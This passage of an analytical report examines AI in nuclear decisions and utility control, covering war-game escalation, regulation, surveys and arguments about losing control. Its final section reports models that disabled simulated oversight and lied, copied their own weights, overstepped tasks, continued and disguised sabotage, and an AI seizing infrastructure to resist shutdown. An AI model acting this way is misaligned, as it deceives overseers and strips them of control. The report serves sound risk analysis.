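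Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 20 of 21 games (95 percent). The count includes every choice from "limited nuclear use" upwards, and two of the higher options are threats rather than strikes. Some games may also have reached that level by accident, so the share with a deliberate strike is probably somewhat lower. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the game's accident rule turned less extreme moves by GPT-5.2 into all-out war the other two times.

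No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Only 25 percent of nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold 17 percent of the time and lost all four matches against other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight matches. The deadline games also had different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

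### Did the game reward escalation?

Payne's rules favoured severe actions. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a big enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a player could destroy the other's cities and win. In one scenario, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. Models may therefore have escalated simply because it was a good way to win.

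But the rules cannot explain everything. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, the game ran for 40 turns without either side going further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne also had no human players for comparison. He cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts, but that experiment used a different game.

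The instructions given to a model also affect how much it escalates. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in a war game taken from an earlier study. This is encouraging for a government that writes the instructions carefully, but a careless or hostile change could make a model escalate more.

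AI could influence a decision on nuclear war as an adviser. The other common objection is that no state plans to let a language model make the decision, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes this. But Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders who come to depend on an AI's advice may carry it out with little thought, which would leave the AI effectively in charge. A leader with three to seven minutes has little time to question a summary. If the adviser never suggests a concession, as in Payne's games, the leader may not think of one.

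These games give governments a reason to test any AI adviser under deadlines as well as in calm conditions, since a model can pass one test and fail the other. They do not measure the probability that such an adviser would start a war.

### Supply, warning, targeting and launch

The decisions that armies hand over to AI may vary widely. Software that predicts which aircraft will need spare parts, for example, does much the same work as a utility's maintenance forecast. A mistake may ground a few aircraft until someone orders the right part. Civilian experience is a reasonable guide to using such software, provided the army allows for an enemy who feeds it false data.

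AI could compare data from missile-warning sensors faster than an officer can, but it might combine the data into a single assessment and hide the separate readings that showed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 to be false. An AI trained mostly on simulated attacks might also mistake a simulation on the live display for a real attack.

Better navigation would have helped the Excalibur hit its coordinates, but it would not have ensured that they were the right target. In the 2003 Iraq war, automated American Patriot air defence batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter for missiles and shot them down, killing three aircrew. People were supervising the batteries, but they had very little time and trusted the system's identification. Patriot used no language model, but any fast system whose operators cannot check its identifications would have the same weakness.

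The Soviet Union went furthest in automating launch decisions. Its Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, could prepare a retaliatory strike if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A few officers in a bunker could then launch rockets that transmitted orders to the missiles. Supporters could argue that it reduced the pressure to fire early, because retaliation no longer depended on leaders surviving. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that it relied so heavily on automation and on so few people. Perimeter shows that a state may automate part of a launch if it fears losing the ability to retaliate, even if it would not choose to in calmer times.

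### Who sets the limits

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also doesn't cover the warning and advice that lead up to the decision, where the false alarms and war games suggest the more immediate risk lies.

A US defence law passed the following month makes it national policy that AI must not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires human action. A stricter bill from 2023, which would have barred spending on launches by autonomous AI, did not become law.

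For other weapons, the main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised substantially in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some systems, such as supervised defences against sudden missile attacks. The exemption makes sense for a ship with seconds to react, but the Patriot incidents show that it can be dangerous.

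The directive permits autonomous weapons, so a supplier may want stricter limits than its customer. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models available for "all lawful uses", but the company objected to allowing them for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes how talks broke down and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, with a formal determination on 3 March.

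A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one to uphold a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but found it reasonable to fear that the company could alter Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

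That fear resembles Ukraine's experience with Starlink, where a supplier's decision affected troops in the field. An army has good reason to avoid software that might stop working in battle. But seventeen former national security officials argued in a court filing on 20 October that developers will have less reason to build safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist a company over one it dislikes. Both concerns can be valid, and whether an AI can choose targets reliably is a separate question.

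Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

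## What the rules require and what inspections and surveys find

An owner that gives an AI control of equipment needs firm limits on what the AI can do, a working fallback and staff who can take over. Governments now recommend all of these, but few laws require them. Inspectors can more easily check whether an owner has a written plan than whether its staff could carry it out, and surveys suggest that many owners' staff could not do so for long.

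### What nine agencies advise

The most detailed official advice is CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American and Australian cyber security agencies wrote with seven others. The nine agencies come from seven countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Owners do not have to follow the advice, which has four principles:

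1. Understand how AI can fail, and train staff to deal with it.
2. Assess whether AI is the right tool for the particular job.
3. Decide who is responsible for the AI, and test it before and after installation.
4. Build in human oversight and a safe way to fail.

The agencies' firmest judgement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. This does not rule out using a language model to summarise maintenance records. The agencies are less firm about AI in general, saying it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

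### Applying the advice to chlorine dosing

Suppose a water company wants an AI to adjust the chlorine dose every five minutes. The agencies list equipment that delivers chemicals among the systems that can harm people, so choosing the dose is almost certainly a safety decision. That rules out a language model, but the company could still use a model trained on the plant's own readings.

The company would first have to document why it needs AI, since the agencies advise owners to consider established technology before AI. The ordinary dosing controller may react late when heavy rain changes the river water, and the company would have to show that an AI could do better.

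It would also have to define success. In the agencies' invented example, an AI that predicts generator failures should cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. The main risk in that example is replacing equipment too early. A dosing AI also needs a measure of harm, such as hours outside the permitted range, because an AI judged only on chemical savings would tend to dose as little as possible.

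Setting the limits takes more thought than capping the pump's speed. The amount of chlorine needed depends on the flow of water:

chlorine added (grams per hour) = flow (cubic metres per hour) × dose (milligrams per litre)

When water flows at 500 cubic metres an hour, a dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre takes 750 grams an hour. If the flow drops to 100 cubic metres an hour at night and the pump keeps adding 750 grams, the dose rises to 7.5 milligrams per litre, even though the pump never exceeds its cap. US rules allow an annual average of 4 milligrams per litre in the water customers receive. The controller therefore has to limit the pump's rate in proportion to the flow, and a separate switch should stop the pump when the water stops.

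The chlorine concentration also needs a lower limit. Disinfection depends roughly on the concentration multiplied by the contact time, so 0.8 milligrams per litre for 30 minutes does about as much as 0.4 for an hour. If the AI halves the concentration and the water still reaches the first customer in 30 minutes, the water gets half the treatment and customers won't taste the difference.

The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without leaving a permanent connection back in. With such a design, an AI on an outside server could only advise. To set the dose itself, it would have to run inside the plant or use a connection that accepts only a single number.

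The operator's AI supplier would have to disclose where the model runs and tell the operator if it discovers that the model can give bad advice. The agencies also want the operator to be able to switch AI features off. A small utility may struggle to get a supplier to agree to these terms.

Testing should start away from the plant and become more realistic in stages. The company could connect a real controller to a simulated treatment works, then simulate a stuck chlorine sensor or cut the link to the AI. The agencies also want owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. If the AI checks for faults 288 times a day and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of checks, operators get about 86 false alarms in a 30-day month. With only one real fault a month, they would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

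Once the AI is running, the company would log what it reads and commands, under an identity that only the AI uses. The company would also set a threshold for switching back to the ordinary controller, such as a measured chlorine level that differs from the AI's prediction by 0.3 milligrams per litre for 15 minutes.

Staff would need to rehearse switching the AI off and dosing by hand, checking the water with portable test kits. The agencies recommend training people to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, but don't say how often to practise or how long a crew should be able to manage without the AI.

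### European law

The EU AI Act makes some of this compulsory. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers will have to manage the risks, document the design, and build systems that record events automatically and that a person can intervene in or stop. Owners will have to assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. EU lawmakers postponed the rules' start date from August 2026 to December 2027.

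Whether the dosing AI would count is open to argument. The Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers health, as a dosing failure could. But the Act's introductory text says safety components of infrastructure protect the system without being necessary for it to function, and gives water pressure monitors as an example. A supplier could argue that a dosing controller is part of the normal process and therefore outside the class, which would mean looser rules for the AI that adds the chlorine than for a pressure monitor.

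The Act has other gaps. Suppliers of systems in this class assess those systems themselves, without an outside certifier. Most systems already in use when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Control equipment lasts so long that some could stay exempt for years. This part of the list leaves out sewage, waste disposal and food, although product-safety law may cover some of their machines. The Act does not cover military systems.

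Two other EU laws cover more sectors but do not deal specifically with AI. The NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in energy, water, sewage, waste, food and other sectors to manage cyber risks, plan how to keep operating during disruptions, and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers threats of every kind, from floods to sabotage. Governments had until July 2026 to identify the organisations it applies to, which then have ten months to put protective measures in place. Many will therefore not reach their first deadline until 2027.

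In the United Kingdom, regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. Among drinking water suppliers, they cover those that serve at least 200,000 people. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend these duties to companies that can control 300 megawatts or more of customers' electrical equipment. It would cover a supplier that could switch 500 megawatts of home batteries with one command, whether or not the supplier used AI.

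### American rules for power and water

Large American grid operators must meet standards that NERC writes and a federal regulator approves, and a violation can cost more than $1 million a day. An operator must be able to move to backup control within two hours of losing its main control centre. Every year it must test the move and run on the backup for at least two hours. These standards mostly cover equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, and the states largely regulate the local lines that supply homes.

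Water companies have much lighter duties. Under a 2018 law, systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their computers, and write an emergency plan. Every five years they must update both and certify to EPA that they have done so, but they don't submit the documents. Most community systems are too small to be covered, though they supply only a small share of the population.

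EPA tried to go further in March 2023 by telling states to include cyber security in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations challenged this in court, arguing that EPA had imposed a new duty without following the proper procedure. EPA withdrew the instruction that October.

Many owners also use NIST's guide to control-system security, which is advice for private companies. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a notice issued on 21 September, announced a draft of the fourth edition, open for comment until 30 November. The draft adds water, sewage, food and agriculture to its introduction to the sectors and expands the advice on listing and monitoring equipment. The main changes do not include AI, although NIST had said in January that it was considering guidance on AI, according to Jamison's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on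 OT Cybersecurity Guide Update* (2026). The 2023 edition remains current until NIST completes the new one.

A presidential order of 29 September tells US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. The order treats the new term as covering the same technologies, so a future rule on "super intelligence" could apply to a system as modest as the dosing model.

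### What inspectors and scanners found

In May 2024 EPA warned that over 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September did not fully comply with the 2018 law. Some still used factory-set passwords or a single login for all staff, weaknesses that attackers have repeatedly exploited. EPA did not choose the systems at random, so the national share may differ. The figure also measures compliance, so a system missing one section of its emergency plan fails just as one with no plan does.

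EPA's inspector general asked a narrower question later that year and got a much lower figure. Investigators looked from the outside at the internet-facing computers of 1,062 drinking-water systems, each serving at least 50,000 people. They found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 systems (9 percent), which together served about 27 million people. This method cannot detect a shared password or a forgotten modem. It also counts weaknesses in office computers that may have no connection to the pumps.

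Internet-wide scans give the largest counts of exposed control systems. In 2024 Censys, a company that maps devices online, counted more than 145,000 exposed control-system services in 175 countries. A service is one way of connecting, so a single device can have several. Many of the services in the United States belonged to building controls such as heating. It is seldom clear from a scan whether a controller runs a town's water supply or an office's air conditioning.

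In October 2024 Censys found almost 400 operator screens for American water facilities exposed on the internet, 40 of which let anyone take control without a password. It told the EPA and the software's manufacturer, and by May 2025 fewer than 6 percent could still be viewed or controlled without a login. Owners can evidently fix some of these weaknesses quickly when someone tells them exactly which screens are exposed.

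The US government does not have a full list of its own networked control systems and other connected devices. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* describes a GAO report of 30 September 2026, which found that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list them, two years after the lists were due. The finding concerns federal buildings such as laboratories and hospitals, and does not directly cover utilities.

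### What owners report about themselves

The SANS Institute's 2025 survey of people who work in industrial security had more than 330 respondents in energy, manufacturing, water, transport and other industries. SANS (2025) reports that 22 percent of organisations had a security incident in the past year. Of those incidents, 40 percent disrupted operations and nearly 20 percent took more than a month to fix. If each affected organisation had one incident, these percentages represent about 73 incidents, 29 disruptions and 14 long recoveries.

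These respondents are probably better prepared than average, because a small utility without a security specialist has nobody to fill in the form. They can report only the incidents they noticed, and many may have noticed few. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* cites Dragos's figure that fewer than 10 percent of control networks worldwide have network monitoring. Dragos sells such monitoring and so benefits from a low figure, but its incident investigations also suggest that monitoring is often lacking. In 2025, 30 percent of its cases began with someone's hunch that something was wrong, and in most of those nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack.

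Regulated sites in the SANS survey had about as many incidents as other sites, but almost 50 percent fewer financial and safety impacts. Rules may help owners limit the damage even if they don't keep intruders out. But regulated sites may also be larger and richer, and the sample had so few incidents that a few bad ones could account for much of the difference.

The most worrying finding is that only 15 percent of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group that wants more government support for control-system security, cites the figure in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, as The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. An organisation that could keep the water flowing but not send out bills might have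 answered no, because it could not fully sustain operations. But these are opinions, and people who have never tried to run a plant by hand for two days may overestimate how well they would do.

| Source | Sample | Question | Result | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2024 | Water systems it inspected | Do they fully comply with the 2018 law? | Over 70% do not | Not a random sample |
| EPA inspector general, 2024 | 1,062 large water systems | Are serious weaknesses visible from outside? | Yes at 97 (9%) | Misses internal weaknesses; includes office computers |
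| Censys, 2024 | Devices across the internet | Do they offer a control-system connection? | Over 145,000 services | Includes building controls |
| GAO, 2026 | 22 federal agencies | Have they fully listed their connected devices? | 7 have | Covers no utilities |
| SANS, 2025 | Over 330 security professionals | Was there an incident in the past year? | 22% say yes | Leaves out unnoticed incidents |
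| SANS, manual operation | Survey respondents | Could they fully sustain it beyond 48 hours? | 15% say yes | Opinion, not a test |
| Dragos | Control networks worldwide | Do they have network monitoring? | Fewer than 10% do | Dragos sells monitoring |

### New York asks what AI its utilities use

None of those counts shows how much AI utilities have installed. On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list, within 60 days, every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. They must also submit their AI policies, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted standards of AI governance. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), utilities will then have to report twice a year, and officials called the effort one of the first of its kind in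 the country.

The first stage of what Utility Dive's headline calls an audit is a request for information, in which the regulator reads what utilities say about themselves. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems early. Most of these uses give AI only a low degree of control.

The answers may be hard to compare because the commission defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. Read literally, that could include an ordinary controller that starts a pump when a tank is low. CISA and ASD's ACSC use nearly the same definition and count such fixed programs as a type of AI, though their advice concentrates on machine learning and language models. A utility that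 counts these controllers could report thousands of systems, while a similar utility that leaves them out could report a dozen.

A utility's list may also leave out AI that the utility doesn't know it has. The nine agencies point out that some control devices now come with AI built in, and advise owners to require suppliers to disclose it. The most useful entries for judging danger would be the commands each system can send and what happens when that system stops.

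In Connecticut, the attorney general and the state's consumer advocate asked for a similar review in October. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the review would cover how much human oversight each AI system has. The attorney general said he knew utilities were using AI, but that the public could not find out how much.

### Abilities that the rules take for granted

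The nine agencies want each AI's commands logged under its own identity, but at many plants the controller would be unable to confirm that identity. Many control networks still use old protocols that do not verify who sent a command, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026), which describes CISA's interviews with operators in water, energy, food, chemicals and transport. An intruder on such a network can impersonate another device, and a log might then record a false command as the AI's own.

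Protocols that can check a digital signature on each message have existed since the early 2000s. In interviews, operators told CISA that they wanted this protection, but that upgrading a component could cost as much as the component itself. Some wrongly believed they would also have to encrypt everything, which would make faults harder to trace. The interviews don't measure how many owners have held off adopting signatures.

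John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that this kind of advice is good but 15 or 20 years late, and that its writers underestimate how hard old equipment is to replace or isolate. His objection applies most to signed commands, which may require new controllers, and less to passwords and exposed screens, as the quick response to Censys's warning showed. NIST has tried to make the advice easier to follow. In June it published three designs for secure remote access at water utilities of different sizes, using products already on sale, according to Eurasia Review.

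Manual operation is a harder problem because it takes people. Suppose a water company has 20 sites, and each needs a visit every four hours when the supervisory system is down. If a visit takes 40 minutes including the drive, one round takes 800 minutes of work, so four people must be on duty at all times. With three eight-hour shifts, that is 12 people a day, not counting cover for days off. A company with six field workers could cope for a day or so with overtime, but not for a week.

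That company could still write a complete emergency plan with manual operation as its fallback, and certify to EPA that it had done so. Someone would have to compare the plan with the staff rota, or hold an exercise, to discover the problem. The grid operators' yearly test is a better model because people have to show that the backup works, though running from a backup control centre for two hours is much easier than running without a control centre for two days. A water regulator could require a utility to switch off its supervisory system, and any AI connected to it, at a few sites for a full day and record how many people it took to keep those sites running.

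## Arguments about losing control of infrastructure to AI

A utility can switch off its AI for a day only if it still has the people and equipment to do the work. Nobody has seen a whole society lose that ability, or lose control of its infrastructure to AI in any other way, so the claim that this could happen rests on argument and on evidence from much smaller cases.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international panel of experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require an AI that has the necessary abilities, tends to use them harmfully, and has been deployed where it has or can gain access. The panel names energy grids among the places where a failure would matter most.

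In February 2026 the panel judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not strong enough to enable loss of control. It also found that experts disagree widely. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident showed that agents can exceed their task on a large scale, but not that they can keep people from regaining control.

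### Gradual delegation

People could also lose control without any AI working against them, simply by relying on it too much. The argument runs as follows:

1. Handing a task to AI usually saves money or improves the service, so each handover is sensible.
2. Once AI does the task, the owner has less reason to train staff for it or maintain manual equipment.
3. After enough handovers, running the service without AI costs more than owners and customers can bear.

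Therefore people can no longer take back control, even if the AI starts to serve them badly.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to educate them, while one funded by oil has less reason to. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would need people less and could gradually stop doing what people want. Infrastructure has a similar check, because a control-room crew can refuse an order to cut off a town. That check is lost if software does the switching, because the order no longer needs anyone's agreement.

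Competition pushes infrastructure owners to hand more control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop learning a skill once they think AI will take it over, so skilled workers could become scarce before AI is ready to do their jobs.

Suppose a water company has 20 trained field workers and needs 12 to run its sites by hand. Two retire each year, and the company doesn't replace them because the AI is working well. After four years it has 12 left, and after five it has 10. If it starts hiring then and training takes two years, it can't run its sites without the AI until year seven at the earliest, even though no single decision not to hire looked dangerous.

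Competition is weaker in much infrastructure than in the markets that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A water company is usually a local monopoly, so it won't lose customers to a rival by keeping more field staff, and a regulator can let it cover their wages through customers' bills. Food distributors, electricity generators and armed forces face more competitive pressure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption weakens predictions about society as a whole, but a single water company could come to depend on AI that already exists.

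The dependence may cause no harm for years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as small disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. For the water company, that event could be a storm in year six that cuts its link to the AI.

The argument depends most on the claim that reversing a handover becomes too expensive, because owners can still reverse one that is merely inconvenient. Utilities could test this by operating manually for one day each year and comparing the costs. If the cost rose faster at utilities that used AI than at similar ones that didn't, the argument would be much stronger. The SANS figure on manual operation is a single measurement, so it can't show whether AI is making matters worse. The evidence that automation causes lasting skill loss is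 also mixed.

### Misdirected goals

An AI can also do harm while doing what its owner asked:

1. The owner gives the AI a measurable target that only partly captures what the owner wants.
2. The AI finds a harmful way to meet the target that the owner did not foresee.
3. The AI's permissions allow it to act that way, and nothing stops it in time.

Therefore an authorised AI can damage a service without an intruder or a broken part.

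For example, a water company might tell an AI to use as little electricity as possible for each cubic metre it pumps. Ignoring losses in the pump,

electricity per cubic metre (kWh) = 0.0027 × height the water can reach (metres)

If the AI lowers the pressure so that water reaches 40 metres instead of 50, it saves 20 percent but also cuts off every house more than 40 metres above the pump. The company can prevent this by setting a minimum pressure, if someone thinks of it beforehand.

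An AI given a good target may still learn the wrong lesson from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Similarly, an AI trained on a town whose demand peaks at breakfast might keep preparing for a breakfast peak after a new factory moved the peak to midnight.

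Language models have made comparable mistakes on computer systems. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) discuss a case from Anthropic's documentation in which someone asked the model to end one evaluation job and it shut down several. They point out that such failures can happen without strong evidence that a model has hidden goals. An agent that made a similar mistake on a power grid, opening too many circuit breakers, could black out a district.

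The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think owners would notice this kind of fault early. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that an AI would have to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, for example, its owner would shut it down and redesign it.

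This is a good reply to concerns about crude mistakes, but a weaker one for faults that appear only in rare conditions and for models that behave differently when tested. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report Anthropic's finding that in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

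The risk therefore depends largely on whether tests and limits would miss the harmful shortcut. Researchers could build a simulated plant with several such shortcuts, give an agent an ordinary target and no hostile messages, and count how often the agent took one. They would need to add new shortcuts regularly, since a developer could train a model to avoid the known ones.

### Seizure

The most dramatic argument is that an AI could take control of infrastructure deliberately:

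1. A future AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people want, and it could not achieve that goal if they shut it down.
2. It can hide its actions, carry out long plans and stop people from regaining control.
3. Control of electricity or water would give it a threat to use against anyone who tried.

Therefore it might seize infrastructure to gain leverage or resist shutdown.

The argument depends on what an AI system does, whether or not it is conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory studies in which models showed simple versions of some of this behaviour. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Researchers told another model that certain files were its own code and weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and it copied them to new servers.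 But the models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, and when they misbehaved they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, Mythos Preview did not start sabotaging research tasks by itself in AISI's later tests. But when testers gave it a record in which sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of earlier models and often disguised what it was doing.

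One objection is that AI itself needs electricity, chips and maintenance, so an AI that shut down the grid would soon shut itself down. A data centre with two days' diesel would stop on the third day of a blackout unless someone delivered more. Its chips would last much longer. If 5 percent of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60 percent would still work after ten years. An AI that kept its own power supply running could therefore go without new chips for years, as long as someone repaired the pumps, cables and generators.

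An AI's dependence on electricity and human maintenance makes a worldwide blackout a poor strategy for it, but this dependence may only delay an AI from seizing infrastructure. It could wait until robots could do the maintenance, or pay or threaten people to do it. It could also cut off power to one city while running in a data centre on another grid, or act on a mistaken belief about what it needed.

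An AI also depends on infrastructure, so people can disconnect its data centre by hand if they know where it is running. If it had copied itself to many data centres, cutting power to all of them would also stop the hospitals, banks and utilities that used them.

The most disputed premise is that an AI would have a conflicting goal. AI abilities are improving, and threatening a city's water would clearly give an AI leverage, but nobody knows whether ordinary training will produce a system that resists shutdown across many situations. Researchers could test this by giving agents long, realistic tasks without telling them to succeed at all costs, then trying to shut them down halfway. If agents that had no sign they were being tested kept resisting, the argument would have much better support.

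Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster caused by an AI acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could help settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to calling some risks speculative and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example supports that objection, because astronomers responded to the 2 percent chance by measuring more carefully.

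*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes tracking the evidence on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in everyday use, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The July 2026 incidents are hard to place on this scale because the agents were taking part in tests but acted against real organisations.

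### Shared failure

The fourth argument needs neither a capable AI nor a bad goal, only a popular one:

1. Many utilities use the same AI model.
2. One fault, such as a bad update, can make the model fail at all of them together.
3. Their fallbacks can't cope with so many failures at once.

Therefore a failure that would have been local can become national.

Suppose 100 utilities each have a 1 percent chance of a serious AI failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more utilities fail in the same year is

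sum from k = 10 to 100 of C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000000076

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k utilities from 100. That is about one in 13 million. If all 100 instead depend on a model with a 1 percent chance of one fault that disables it everywhere, the chance is one in 100.

Both cases average one failed utility a year. But with independent failures, at least one utility fails in about 63 years out of 100, which gives the others regular warnings. With the shared fault, 99 years out of 100 pass without any failure, so the more dangerous arrangement usually has the better safety record.

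Good fallbacks can greatly reduce the danger. In the last two rows of the table, the shared fault still has a 1 percent probability, but each utility has a fallback that works or fails independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that ten or more utilities fail in the same year |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 13 million |
| Shared fault, no working fallbacks | 1 in 100 |
| Shared fault, each fallback works 90% of the time | About 1 in 180 |
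| Shared fault, each fallback works 95% of the time | About 1 in 3,500 |

Raising each fallback's reliability from 90 to 95 percent cuts the chance of a large failure by a factor of almost 20. This would not hold if the fallbacks also had something in common, such as the same make of controller or the same contractor dispatching emergency crews.

A utility may not know which AI components it shares with other utilities. For example, two companies could buy assistants from different suppliers that both run on the same model. Thapa and colleagues list document collections, software libraries and update channels as other shared components whose failure could affect several systems, and find that tools for listing an AI system's components are still immature. They also find little evidence on AI failures spreading between systems, since only 23 of the 226 sources in their review dealt with it.

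Sceptics can point out that equipment varies between plants. A wrong command that empties a tank at one plant might do nothing at another, where the pump has a different controller and a float switch. Thapa and colleagues similarly point out that attackers still need to understand the engineering of each site. Utilities could also use several AI models, though the evidence that different models fail on different occasions is weak.

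The calculation depends most on the assumption that one fault would do serious harm at many different sites. Regulators could start testing this assumption by counting how many utilities use each model, which New York's new inventory may make possible. Engineers could then load the same faulty update into test copies of several utilities' systems and see how many fail.

Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. They concede that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss. They think the greater problem would be one company having so much power, so they recommend decentralisation.

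### Why the handover may be slow and limited

Sceptics mainly argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each step had to be safe enough to try on a road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too.

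One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also supports the other side. A widely used hospital program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in effect revealed the diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why caution slows adoption, but hospitals had installed the program before anyone found the problem. Google's cooling system also moved from giving advice to taking control within two years, although mistakes there were less dangerous.

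A utility may take years to buy its first AI system, but updates to that system can arrive overnight. Slow procurement therefore protects well against a sudden handover of control, but much less against a fault in a model that many utilities already use.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer fail-safes, narrow permissions, audits and actions that people can reverse to having a person approve every action, which they think often becomes a formality. In a nuclear reactor, for instance, simple automatic devices handle anything too fast for people, who keep control of the overall system. These measures would help against the dangers described in all four arguments, since a fixed limit on pressure works whether the AI has a bad target, a hidden goal or a faulty update.

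They also expect the market to punish unsafe companies, citing the self-driving car company Cruise, which lost its licence after a poor safety record and fell behind its rival Waymo. A household can't switch water suppliers, so a regulator would have to punish an unsafe one. Their analysis leaves out military AI, where competition is fiercest and much of the evidence is secret.

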